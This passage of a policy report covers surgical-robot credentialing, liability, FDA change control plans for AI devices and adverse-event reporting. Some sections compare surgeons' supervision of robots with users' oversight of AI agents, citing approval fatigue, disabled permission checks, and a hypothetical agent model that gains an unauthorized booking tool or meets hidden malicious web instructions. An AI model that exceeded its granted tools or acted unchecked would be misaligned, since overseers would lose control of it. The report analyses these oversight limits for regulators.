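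Part of the problem may be how programmes give the ratings. *Investigating Program Differences in ACGME General Surgery* (2025) found that many rate residents uniformly by year of training, and a rating that only reflects seniority cannot identify a weak surgeon. Another, more favourable explanation is that these studies could follow only graduates. If programmes retrain or hold back their weakest residents, the ratings could protect patients and still predict little among those who graduate.

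### How a qualified surgeon gets robot privileges

A qualified surgeon needs privileges to use a robot. Privileges are a hospital's permission to perform particular procedures or use particular equipment. Before granting them, the hospital checks the surgeon's training and experience, a process called credentialing.

*Training and credentialing in robotic general surgery* proposes assessments for each stage. Surgeons first complete the manufacturer's course and show they can set up the robot, attach it to the patient and detach it in an emergency. They then do simulator exercises with pass marks for skills such as controlling the camera and using energy devices safely. *Impact of case-specific learning goal on robotic-assisted surgery care delivery* describes a teaching hospital that requires residents to score at least 90% on the simulator and assist at the bedside in five robotic operations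 before they sit at the console.

The newcomer then performs proctored cases, operating on patients while another surgeon, preferably a more experienced one, observes. To keep the privileges, the surgeon must usually perform a minimum number of operations. A policy from Stony Brook Medicine, a hospital system in New York, requires ten robotic cases every two years and a satisfactory quality review.

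Huffman, Rosen and colleagues (2021), in *Are current credentialing requirements for robotic surgery adequate to ensure surgeon proficiency?*, compared the policies of 42 US hospitals:

| Requirement | What the policies said |
|---|---|
| Proctored cases before independent use | 3.24 on average, range 1 to 10 |
| Robotic cases per year to keep privileges | 7.19 on average, range 1 to 15 |
| Any rule on keeping privileges | 34 of 42 hospitals |
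| Longest allowed gap between robotic cases | 11 of 42 hospitals |

A surgeon could therefore qualify after one observed operation at one hospital but need ten at another. Hospitals rarely required objective assessment of the surgeon's continuing performance or monitoring of patient outcomes, and Huffman and colleagues conclude that the policies are probably inadequate.

Three proctored cases looks low compared with published learning curves. *Evaluation of the learning curve in robot‐assisted knee arthroplasty* found that surgeons needed about 20 operations on average to become proficient, with a range of 3 to 53. For bowel surgery, *Is robotic colorectal surgery worth the cost?* gives a range of 20 to 50 operations. Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026), in *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, cite estimates of 150 to 250 for prostate removal.

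A surgeon who is still improving is not necessarily dangerous, though. Many of these studies define proficiency by operating time. *Robotic versus laparoscopic intracorporeal anastomosis learning curve*, a review of joining bowel inside the abdomen, found complication rates comparable to those of conventional keyhole surgery even in the early phase. For the prostate operation, however, Keenan and colleagues report that injuries to blood vessels are concentrated in a surgeon's first 50 cases. Given these differences, a single national number of proctored cases would make little sense, but a hospital could set a separate number for each operation.

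Good proctoring may also shorten the learning curve. *The learning curve of robotic esophagectomy*, a paper on surgery to remove the gullet, includes a study in which the proctor had needed 70 operations to become proficient and the trainee needed 24. The trainee may have been a quicker learner, or may have learned a technique that the proctor had already refined.

Nobody has shown that credentialing itself makes patients safer. The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery* (2024) states that no data link credentialing to surgeons' performance or patients' outcomes, and it calls for some. Hospitals have good reasons to think surgeons should practise on a simulator before operating on patients, but they don't know which of their requirements matter most.

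### Supervising a robot that acts alone

Hospitals grant these privileges based on whether a surgeon can operate the robot. If the robot carries out a step by itself, the surgeon has to approve its plan, watch it work, notice any error and take over before the patient is hurt. Skill at the console doesn't guarantee that a surgeon can do this well.

A supervising surgeon can prevent an injury only by noticing the robot's error, deciding to intervene and stopping the robot before it does harm. Suppose a cutter is moving at 2 mm per second toward an artery 6 mm away. The surgeon has three seconds to stop it. If it takes two seconds to see the problem and two more to decide and press the button, the surgeon is too late. At half the speed, the same surgeon would have two seconds to spare. Engineers can therefore make supervision easier by slowing the robot near important structures.

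Few robots work alone on patients, so there is little direct evidence on how quickly surgeons take over from them. Continuing the operation may also be harder than stopping the machine. The Singapore surgeons who abandoned robotic knee replacements had to finish the operations by hand, and the one failure in live rabbits came from a bad handover from surgeon to robot. Keenan and colleagues warn that even in teleoperation, sitting at a console away from the patient may make a surgeon slower to recognize bleeding or a perforated organ.

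Surgeons may also see an error and fail to recognize it as one. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, in *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, describe automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They compare the danger to a 2003 finding that surgeons injured the bile duct during gallbladder removal because they had misread the anatomy. If a robot misidentified the duct, a surgeon who made the same mistake would approve the cut.

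Over a longer period, surgeons might lose the skills they need to take over. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026) argue in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* that doctors who hand complex reasoning to AI will practise it less and be more vulnerable when the AI fails. Their paper is a viewpoint on language models and contains no measurements, but the argument applies fairly well to the knee robot. A surgeon who used the robot for every patient would perform the conventional operation only after the robot had failed, and would have little recent practice at it.

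Hospitals could address this by changing their requirements for privileges. The policies that Huffman and colleagues collected set a minimum number of robotic cases, whereas a surgeon supervising an autonomous robot might need a minimum number of manual ones. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend certifying clinicians for each AI tool, with training on how it fails and when to override it. An examiner could test these skills directly in a simulator by making the robot go wrong at a known moment, then recording whether the surgeon noticed and how long they took to stop it.

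### Who is liable when supervision fails

Hashimoto and colleagues report that surgeons interviewed in qualitative studies generally accept final responsibility for the patient, as "captain of the ship". Courts have tended to agree, holding doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software and reasoning that doctors must verify critical information themselves. A surgeon who follows a bad AI recommendation may be negligent if a reasonably careful surgeon would have recognized the mistake.

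Liability can extend beyond the surgeon. A developer can be liable for a defective design, poor testing or a failure to warn about known limits, and a hospital for choosing an unsuitable system, skipping updates or keeping a system that performs badly. A developer may also use contracts to pass some of the financial risk to the hospital.

Keenan and colleagues reviewed 61 American malpractice cases involving robotic surgery. Most verdicts went to the defence (77.8% in 2014–2021), but patients who received damages got about $1.25 million on average. In one case, a patient died after staff missed a bowel leak following a robotic hysterectomy, and the verdict assigned 40% of the fault to the surgeon, 40% to a staffing agency and 20% to the hospital. Nearly a third of claims alleged a lack of informed consent, apparently often because patients had not understood how inexperienced their surgeon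 was with the robot.

The cases that Keenan and colleagues describe in detail involve da Vinci, where the surgeon directs the instruments, so they offer limited guidance on a surgeon who was only watching. Hashimoto and colleagues call formal precedent scarce. The test of what a careful surgeon would have done could still work if the error was visible for half a minute. But even a careful surgeon could not have prevented damage that the robot did in half a second, and blaming the surgeon would not make the next patient safer. The patient would then have a better argument against the maker, who chose the robot's speed, or against the hospital if it had ignored earlier warnings.

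### One patient or hundreds of prompts

Someone supervising an AI agent has the same four tasks as the surgeon but does them in very different conditions. The surgeon watches one patient, has trained for years and can lose hospital privileges. The user of a programming agent may get dozens or hundreds of permission requests while trying to do something else, and nobody has checked whether they understand the commands.

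Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the requests were harmless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% of testers refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and missed six that testers had refused.

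The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. Still, the decline within a session matches the "approval fatigue" that Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and real users are unlikely to be so much more careful that the problem disappears.

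According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a certain kind of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A surgeon can't waive a hospital's rules like this. The nearest equivalent to hospital privileges is a setting that lets a company's administrators fix the permission mode for all their staff.

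Users can also supervise by interrupting. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to monitoring and intervening, which is roughly what happens when a senior surgeon gives a resident more freedom. Only some interruptions were corrections. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32%), and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

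Human involvement also fell as tasks became harder. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Residents, by contrast, generally wait longer for independence in harder procedures, such as colon surgery, than in simpler ones, such as treating a soft tissue infection. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in long tasks, and that complex work may come from more experienced users. Both explanations are plausible, but neither makes complex tasks safer to leave unsupervised.

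The agent can make up for some of this by asking for help, as a good resident would. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This is encouraging, although Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. For example, it could ask which of two designs the user prefers, then later run a dangerous command without asking.

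### Saving review for consequential actions

One response to these findings is to have people review fewer, better-chosen actions. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its developer interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person who had to approve only those would get eight requests per thousand actions. The company opposes rules that require approval of every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. It wants regulators to ask whether someone is in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. It also advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when its automated check is on.

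Pan and colleagues propose something similar for doctors. They would set the amount of review according to how severe and irreversible the harm could be, how urgent the decision is, how uncertain the AI's answer is and whether bias could distort it. Software could send routine follow-up reminders within fixed rules, but a doctor would always have to decide on a chemotherapy dose. A task would also move to a stricter tier if the patient became unstable or the data were incomplete. (Whether the law should require a doctor's review at all is a separate dispute.)

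People may pay more attention when they have something substantial to review. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but they at least show that users read the plans. A surgeon using the knee robot also makes most of the important decisions at the planning stage, before the cutter moves.

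Deciding which actions are consequential is difficult. Anthropic's 0.8% comes from Claude classifying single actions, often without knowing what happened next, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often undo a mistake. The proportion could be much higher in banking or medicine. Several reversible actions can also have an irreversible result when combined. An agent might copy a customer list into a shared folder and then make the folder public. Its user could undo both actions, but a stranger might already have downloaded the list.

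Monitoring can't replace approval for actions that finish too quickly to interrupt. A surgeon can stop a bone mill halfway through a cut, but a user who sees an AI agent send the wrong email is too late to stop it.

Showing people fewer requests might not make them much better at catching the dangerous ones, either. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen relatively few requests. A rare warning that explained what the user stood to lose might work better, but the experiment didn't test one. For more reliable protection, Willison wants agents to run without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The joint limits in the live rabbit study were a safeguard of this kind, because they didn't depend on a surgeon noticing a problem.

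## Updates approved in advance

When the FDA authorizes a surgical robot, it reviews one version of its software, and surgeons learn to supervise that version. If the maker later retrains the software on new data, the robot may behave in ways that neither the FDA nor the surgeons have examined.

Under the usual American rule, a maker must apply again before introducing a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This works well enough for a machine whose maker redesigns a joint every few years. It works less well for learned software, because the maker may want to retrain it several times a year, and each retraining can change how it responds to any image, including ones it already handled well.

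A maker can avoid repeated applications by freezing the software. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that companies in Europe often do this because of the paperwork and cost of a new assessment. But frozen software can become less accurate as patients, equipment and clinical practice change.

In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a device maker describes the changes it expects to make and the tests that each must pass. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device. The maker then doesn't have to apply again to release an update that fits the plan and passes its tests. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) compares this to a programming method in which developers write the tests before the code, "but you're getting your tests pre-approved".

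### Section 515C

The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the federal device statute. Under that section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a change does not need a new 510(k) or premarket approval supplement if it is consistent with an authorized plan. FDA staff explained in a webinar that the section covers every type of device, not only those with AI.

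The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A maker therefore can't sell a robot with a serious known hazard and promise to remove the hazard in a later update. If the FDA cleared the device through the 510(k) route, the changed version must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require the maker to update the label and meet performance requirements, and to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

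Section 515C also limits predicate creep. A company that names a competitor's robot as its predicate must compare its own robot with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version the competitor has since changed under a plan. But if the competitor later files a new application for the updated robot and the FDA clears it, the updated version becomes an eligible predicate. When reviewing that application, the FDA would look at how the updated robot performs, but it does not intend to review again whether each planned change was adequate.

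The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the agency wants in a plan for AI software. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025 with the same three-part structure. It applies to all three main routes to market. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application. A maker can propose a different approach if it satisfies the law.

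### What goes into a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the maker expects afterwards. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will carry out the update, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends that the maker propose a limited number of specific changes that it can test.

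The second part is the modification protocol, which explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- **Data management** covers how the maker will collect new data, make sure they represent the device's patients, and decide what the correct answer is in each case. Developers must not have access to the test data while they are building the update.
- **Retraining** covers which parts of the software may change and what starts the process, such as a certain amount of new data or a drop in accuracy.
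- **Performance evaluation** covers the measurements, the statistical tests and the pass marks, all of which the maker sets beforehand.
- **Update procedures** cover how the maker will install the new version, tell users about it and monitor it. (Monitoring also applies to devices that never change.)

If the software controls hardware, as it does in a surgical robot, the maker also has to test how the update affects the hardware. Suppose an update helps a robot recognize arteries more accurately but takes 0.3 seconds longer. A cutter moving at 2 mm per second would travel an extra 0.6 mm before it stopped, which a test on stored images would not reveal.

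The FDA also wants makers to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one. Without the comparison to the original, small losses could add up. If each version were allowed to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, software that started at 98% could fall to 93% after five updates, even though each update passed.

The third part, the impact assessment, describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what happens if the maker introduces them all. For example, a new camera and retrained software might each work well on its own, but the software might perform badly on images from the new camera.

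### Which changes need a new application

The FDA describes three types of change that may be suitable for a plan. The first is better performance from retraining on more data of the same kind. The second is a change in inputs or compatibility, such as accepting images from another make of scanner. The third is a limited change in use, such as adapting the software to a group of patients within the population already authorized. Every change must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA generally expects the device to stay within its more detailed indications for use.

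The guidance illustrates these limits with imaginary devices, including the following:

| Device | Change within its plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care software that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Fewer false alarms, with about the same ability to detect instability | Predicting instability before it starts |
| Software that helps clinicians assess skin lesions | Use with more smartphones whose cameras meet a stated standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
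| Software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes | Better detection, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

In the intensive-care example, the maker retrains the software to detect instability better and then notices that the software can also predict instability. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new application to add that use to the label. As the example shows, retraining can give even software with a narrow purpose an ability that nobody planned.

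The maker must also follow the agreed method. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan covers the retraining, but the maker has to use a different standard than the plan specifies for deciding which answers are correct. The maker then probably needs a new application, however well the software performs.

Some software could retrain itself after it goes on sale. The FDA is willing to consider plans for this and suggests that makers set clear limits on how much these updates can change the software. Such plans are harder to assess because an update could reach a patient without anyone at the company reviewing it first.

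### When an update fails its test

If an update misses its pass mark, the maker must record the failure and not install the update on the device. The maker may repeat the test only if an investigation finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. A power cut during testing would presumably qualify, but an unusually difficult set of patients probably would not.

Releasing a failed update would deviate from the plan. The FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to ship between states. The agency could seize the device or seek a court order. These penalties are stronger than what a company would face for breaking a voluntary promise about testing.

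The FDA is less definite about updates that pass and later cause problems. In a list of questions for makers to consider, it asks whether they will have criteria or a plan for rolling devices back to an earlier version. A sensible maker of surgical robots would have both.

### A hypothetical plan for recognizing blood vessels

A hypothetical robot cuts tissue during gallbladder surgery while a surgeon watches. Its software searches the camera image for blood vessels and stops the cutter when one is too close. The plan and all the numbers here are also invented.

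Version 1, which the FDA has authorized, recognizes 98.2% of vessels but stops unnecessarily in 12% of images with no vessel nearby. The plan lets the maker retrain the software to reduce these false stops. It requires a test on 2,000 images with a vessel near the cutter, each from a different patient, and another 2,000 without one. An update passes if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of vessels recognized is at least 97%, and if false stops occur in at most 9% of the images without a vessel. The maker must also show on a physical robot that the cutter stops as quickly as before.

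| Version | Vessels missed, out of 2,000 | Vessels recognized (95% confidence interval) | False stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 98.2% (97.5–98.7%) | 12% | Authorized |
| 2 | 50 | 97.5% (96.7–98.1%) | 6% | Failed |
| 3 | 34 | 98.3% (97.6–98.8%) | 8% | Passed and released |

Version 2 fails because its true recognition rate could be as low as 96.7%, even though its measured rate is above 97% and it has the fewest false stops. The maker records the failure, keeps version 1 on its robots and goes back to retraining. It can't lower the threshold or remove the hardest images without asking the FDA.

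The maker should also use new test images for version 3, because its developers may have learned something about the old ones from the failure. Even with new images, repeated attempts weaken the test. Software with a true recognition rate of exactly 97% would pass the recognition test about 2.5% of the time by luck, but a maker that tried 20 such versions would have about a 40% chance of at least one passing. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or make the threshold stricter after each failure.

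Version 3 passes and goes to every hospital. Under version 1, surgeons had to stop the cutter by hand in about 0.4% of operations because the software had missed a vessel. The plan requires a rollback if this happens in more than 1% of the first 500 operations with a new version. With version 3, it happens in nine of the 500, or 1.8%. If the true rate were still 0.4%, the probability of nine or more cases would be less than one in a thousand.

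The maker restores version 1 between operations, checks that the automatic stop works and warns surgeons to expect more false stops again. It then finds that most of the missed vessels were at hospitals with a new type of light, which was rare in the test images. Version 1 has a longer record, but it may not work well under that light either, so the maker still has to test it there. The rollback also doesn't undo any injuries that version 3 caused.

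### How many devices have plans

Few makers of AI devices have used these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher proportion for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 (16.7%), and more than half of those were in radiology. The two studies used different lists of devices, so the figures don't show whether use of the plans rose or fell.

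At least one surgical robot, Moon Surgical's camera holder Maestro, has an update plan, which the FDA cleared in 2025. Innolitics' copy of the file shows that the plan covers ScoPilot, Maestro's AI feature for moving the camera. The plan allows the company to develop, test and release new versions of the feature, according to Medical Device Developments' *FDA approves AI advancements in Moon Surgical's Maestro system*. By contrast, the FDA's record of the December 2025 clearance for the da Vinci SP lists no authorized plan.

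Dabek and colleagues also checked what was reported about each plan. They found a list of changes for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. They found all four for only 72%. The FDA's public files generally contain summaries, so the plan the agency reviewed may well have included any missing element. But a hospital relying on a summary that left out the notification method would not know how it would hear about an update. Among plans with a reported method, 70% used changes to the label or instructions, while only 30% used direct messages to customers. A surgeon could easily miss a change in the instructions for a robot they have used for years.

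Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and say they don't know what is holding makers back. One likely reason is that makers have to know, before they start selling a device, what they will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* criticizes a European proposal to introduce similar plans, arguing that companies with innovative AI often can't anticipate the changes. Some makers may also drop a plan to avoid delay, since the FDA can authorize a device without it if the two sides can't resolve the plan's problems.

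The plans can work when the task is narrow. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. The new version had to meet the original's targets for overall accuracy and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. The developers never used the same patient's data for both training and testing. Testing a surgical robot is harder because the result also depends on the instruments, the tissue and the surgeon's reaction.

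### Whether a plan could raise a robot's autonomy

Section 515C contains no rule about autonomy, and the FDA does not include increased autonomy among the types of change it describes as suitable for a plan. In most cases, such an increase would probably need a new application. For example, TSolution One is authorized for use under the surgeon's direction, and a version that approved its own cutting plan would no longer fit that description. In the FDA's skin-lesion example, letting patients use the software without a clinician also falls outside the plan, because it introduces risks that the original plan did not consider.

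A maker could still try to include more autonomy from the start. Suppose a stitching robot initially needed a surgeon's approval for every stitch. Its plan might let it place a whole row after one approval if surgeons had rejected fewer than 1% of its proposed stitches in the first 200 patients. Before the robot went on sale, the FDA would have to assess the risks of letting it stitch a whole row. In effect, the FDA would authorize the greater autonomy at the outset, and the plan would determine when the maker could switch it on.

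This would be real graduated autonomy approval, which no other part of the American system provides after a device is on sale. But data from the first 200 patients would show only how well the robot chose stitches while a surgeon checked each one. The maker would need a separate test, perhaps in a simulator, of whether surgeons would notice a bad stitch in the middle of a row. It would also have to keep the robot within its intended use at both stages.

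The FDA might accept such a plan for a camera, where a mistake is usually easy to correct, but it would be much harder to justify for cutting. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, point out that surgical technology guides irreversible actions in real time, while a doctor often has time to check a computer's diagnosis. They would put any system that can start irreversible actions by itself in their highest risk category and require extensive clinical trials before it goes on sale. A plan that increased autonomy automatically after a modest number of cases would fit poorly with their proposal.

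### When another company changes the model

The hypothetical vessel recognizer has one job, and its maker controls the software. Many newer products instead depend on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and used in many different products. The model's developer might update it to make it better at programming, and the same update might change how it interprets a surgeon's request.

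Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists features that a foundation model can affect, including when the product refuses a request and how it formats its output. A robot might use such a model to turn spoken requests into camera movements. After an update to the model, it might refuse a request that mentions bleeding, or return "5 mm" where the robot's software expects only "5". Either could stop the camera from responding, even though the robot's maker had changed nothing.

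The FDA raised this problem in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. Arnold & Porter explain that a device might change because its maker updates it, because the model keeps evolving or because an outside developer updates the model. The FDA asks which changes a maker could document in its own records and which should need permission first. It mentions change control plans as one option. The device might also have to repeat the tests it passed before authorization.

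The FDA says it evaluates the finished device, not the foundation model alone. The device's maker is therefore responsible for the effects of updates to the model that it did not make and may not know about. The agency asks whether contracts and technical controls could help makers detect such updates. A contract could require the model's developer to give notice and keep the old version available. Innolitics, which advises device makers and would benefit from such work, has proposed running a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes. This would be a useful backup, but a changed model could be in use for most of a day before the test found it. A contract that fixed the model's version would prevent the change from reaching patients.

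Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, identifies a more basic difficulty. Under current quality rules, makers retest a device after release when they change its design, but generative AI may drift without any distinct change. Lenz also criticizes the discussion paper for not explaining how makers should set pass marks for systems whose outputs vary. Both problems affect change control plans, which need an event that starts the testing and a definition of success. Success is fairly easy to define for a vessel recognizer, but not for a system that answers any question a surgeon might ask.

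### The proposed master file

Device makers often can't test a foundation model thoroughly because its developer keeps important information secret. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The developer would give the FDA confidential information about the model, and device makers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the information the FDA lists for the file includes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and any commitment to announce updates.

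One file could support many applications, which would save work for the developer and the FDA. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each maker would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective. Because of confidentiality, a maker might be able to refer to a list of known failures in the file but not read it, and so could not design tests around those failures.

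The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Medical devices may be a small part of a large developer's business, so the developer could decide that the extra sales aren't worth the trouble. Even a complete file would describe the model only as of the file's last update. The most useful item for change control is probably the commitment to announce updates, if the developer gives device makers enough time to test the new version.

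Responsibility for a harmful update also remains unclear. Guzman and colleagues warn that when one company makes a surgical device and another supplies its software, current rules don't make clear who must monitor performance and report injuries. FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, doesn't change any of this yet. The agency says it is not proposing policy and leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. The comment period ended on 19 October.

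### A narrower plan for AI agents

General AI agents have the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's Dots began using different models for some tasks within about two months of their launch. No developer could list in advance everything a new model would do differently, so none could write a plan like the FDA's for the agent as a whole.

A narrower plan could specify what must stay the same when the model changes. The plan for an agent that books travel might list the tools the agent can use (a calendar, two booking sites and one payment card), limit each booking to $500 and require the user's approval for anything non-refundable. The developer could then replace the model without a new review if the replacement passed a fixed set of tests. Adding a tool or raising the spending limit would need separate approval.

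The tests would cover those tools and permissions. For instance, the new model might have to complete 3,000 simulated bookings without an unauthorized payment. As with operations, this would rule out a failure rate above about 0.1% at 95% confidence. A developer could run the bookings in a day, whereas surgeons would need years to perform that many operations with a new robot, so frequent retesting is much more practical for software agents. However, simulated bookings would miss some of the tricks and errors found on real websites, and the developer would have to add tests for malicious instructions hidden in web pages.

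This plan would also be less burdensome than an autonomy certificate that lapsed whenever the developer changed the model. But the plan depends on the agent's software to enforce its limits. Like the intensive-care software in the FDA's example, a new model might have abilities that nobody planned. It could open an account with a third booking site and so gain a tool that the plan did not include. A test of ordinary bookings might never reveal this, but software that blocked every site not on the list would prevent it.

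If the new model failed, the agent's developer would keep the old one running. That may not be possible if another company supplies the model and has withdrawn the old version. The developer could ask for a contract that guarantees a period when both versions are available. Without that overlap, the safest response would be to let the agent suggest bookings but not make payments until a replacement passed.

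## Surveillance after a device is on the market

A maker can roll back a harmful update only if it finds out about the harm. Trials before sale are usually too small to reveal rare injuries, so regulators depend on what hospitals and makers tell them once a device is in ordinary use. Regulators receive thousands of reports about surgical robots, but the rate of injury is hard to work out from these reports.

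### From a broken instrument to a recall

Suppose the tip of a robot's instrument breaks during a prostate operation and falls into the patient. The surgeon finds the piece, and the patient recovers normally. Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but reporting a malfunction like this one is voluntary.

The hospital will often complain to the maker anyway, if only to get a replacement. The maker then has to judge whether the same fault would likely cause a death or serious injury if it happened again. If so, it has 30 calendar days to report the malfunction to the FDA. The limit is five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

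If the broken tip had seriously injured the patient, the hospital would have had ten working days to tell the maker, which would then have reported the injury to the FDA. A hospital reports an injury directly to the FDA only if it doesn't know who made the device. If the patient had died, the hospital would have had to tell both the maker and the FDA.

The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). A typical entry names the device, classifies the event as a malfunction, injury or death, and describes what happened, often with the maker's explanation. Some makers may send quarterly summaries of malfunctions instead of individual reports, so one entry can represent many broken tips.

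Meanwhile, the maker examines the instrument. If it finds a bad batch, it will normally start a recall itself. If the recall is meant to reduce a risk to health, the maker must notify the FDA within ten working days. As RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* explains, a recall doesn't always require users to return the product or stop using it. Hospitals would send back defective tips, but a software fault might need only an update or a new warning.

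If a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death and its maker refuses to act, the FDA can order the maker to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The agency can order a recall after offering the maker a hearing.

All of this takes longer when makers report late. MedTech Dive describes a study in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, of about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Makers submitted 71% of them on time and 9.1% after more than 180 days. Another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, so the true share of late reports could be considerably higher. Three makers accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that the FDA could greatly reduce late reporting by pursuing a few companies.

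### Required studies, registries and European reports

The FDA can also require a maker to collect evidence after a device goes on sale. It can make further studies a condition of premarket approval. Most surgical robots reach the market through 510(k) clearance, so the agency would usually need a separate order under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It can issue one if a device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. The maker then has 30 days to propose a plan and 15 months to begin surveillance.

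A registry collects information about every patient who has a certain operation or device, including those who had no problems. The FDA has encouraged but not required hospitals, professional societies and manufacturers to set up registries for surgical robots. These registries could show how surgeons learn and how patients fare years later.

European rules require more routine analysis. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a maker must report a serious incident within 15 days, a death or unexpected serious deterioration within 10, and a serious threat to public health within two. It must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents. It must plan how it will collect clinical data after sale or justify not doing so. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the maker writes a periodic safety report that includes sales volume, an estimate of how many people use the device and, where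 practicable, how often they use it. These figures let regulators compare harms with use, but outsiders generally don't have them because makers send the reports to notified bodies and authorities instead of publishing them.

### Robot reports from 2000 to 2013

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016) is the largest study of robot reports. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues wrote software to search more than 2.9 million MAUDE records for reports involving surgical robots and extract details from the written descriptions, and they checked the results by hand. In 2026, Keenan and colleagues still described these data as the most comprehensive available.

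The search found 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Makers and distributors had submitted about 98% of them. The following faults affected patients or interrupted operations:

| Fault | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Operations finished without the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
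| Electrical sparks or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Instruments moving or switching unintentionally, or not working | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Loss or blurring of the picture | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |

A system error means the robot's own safety checks detected a fault and stopped it. These checks presumably prevented some injuries, but in 62% of the reported cases the surgeon had to finish without the robot. A safe stop can still lead to harm. In one report, an electronic part failed during a chest operation and the robot stopped. The surgeon moved the camera by hand instead of switching to another technique, the operation became very long, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues attribute the injury to the failed part, inadequate training and possibly poor decisions.

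They also read a sample of reports to see what the reporters thought had caused the harm. Of 410 injuries, 62% involved a malfunction and 7% a mistake by the surgical team. Hospitals are less likely to send a device report about human error, so these figures don't show that machines injure more patients than surgeons do. Reporters attributed half of 86 deaths to the inherent risks of surgery and gave no cause for nearly a third.

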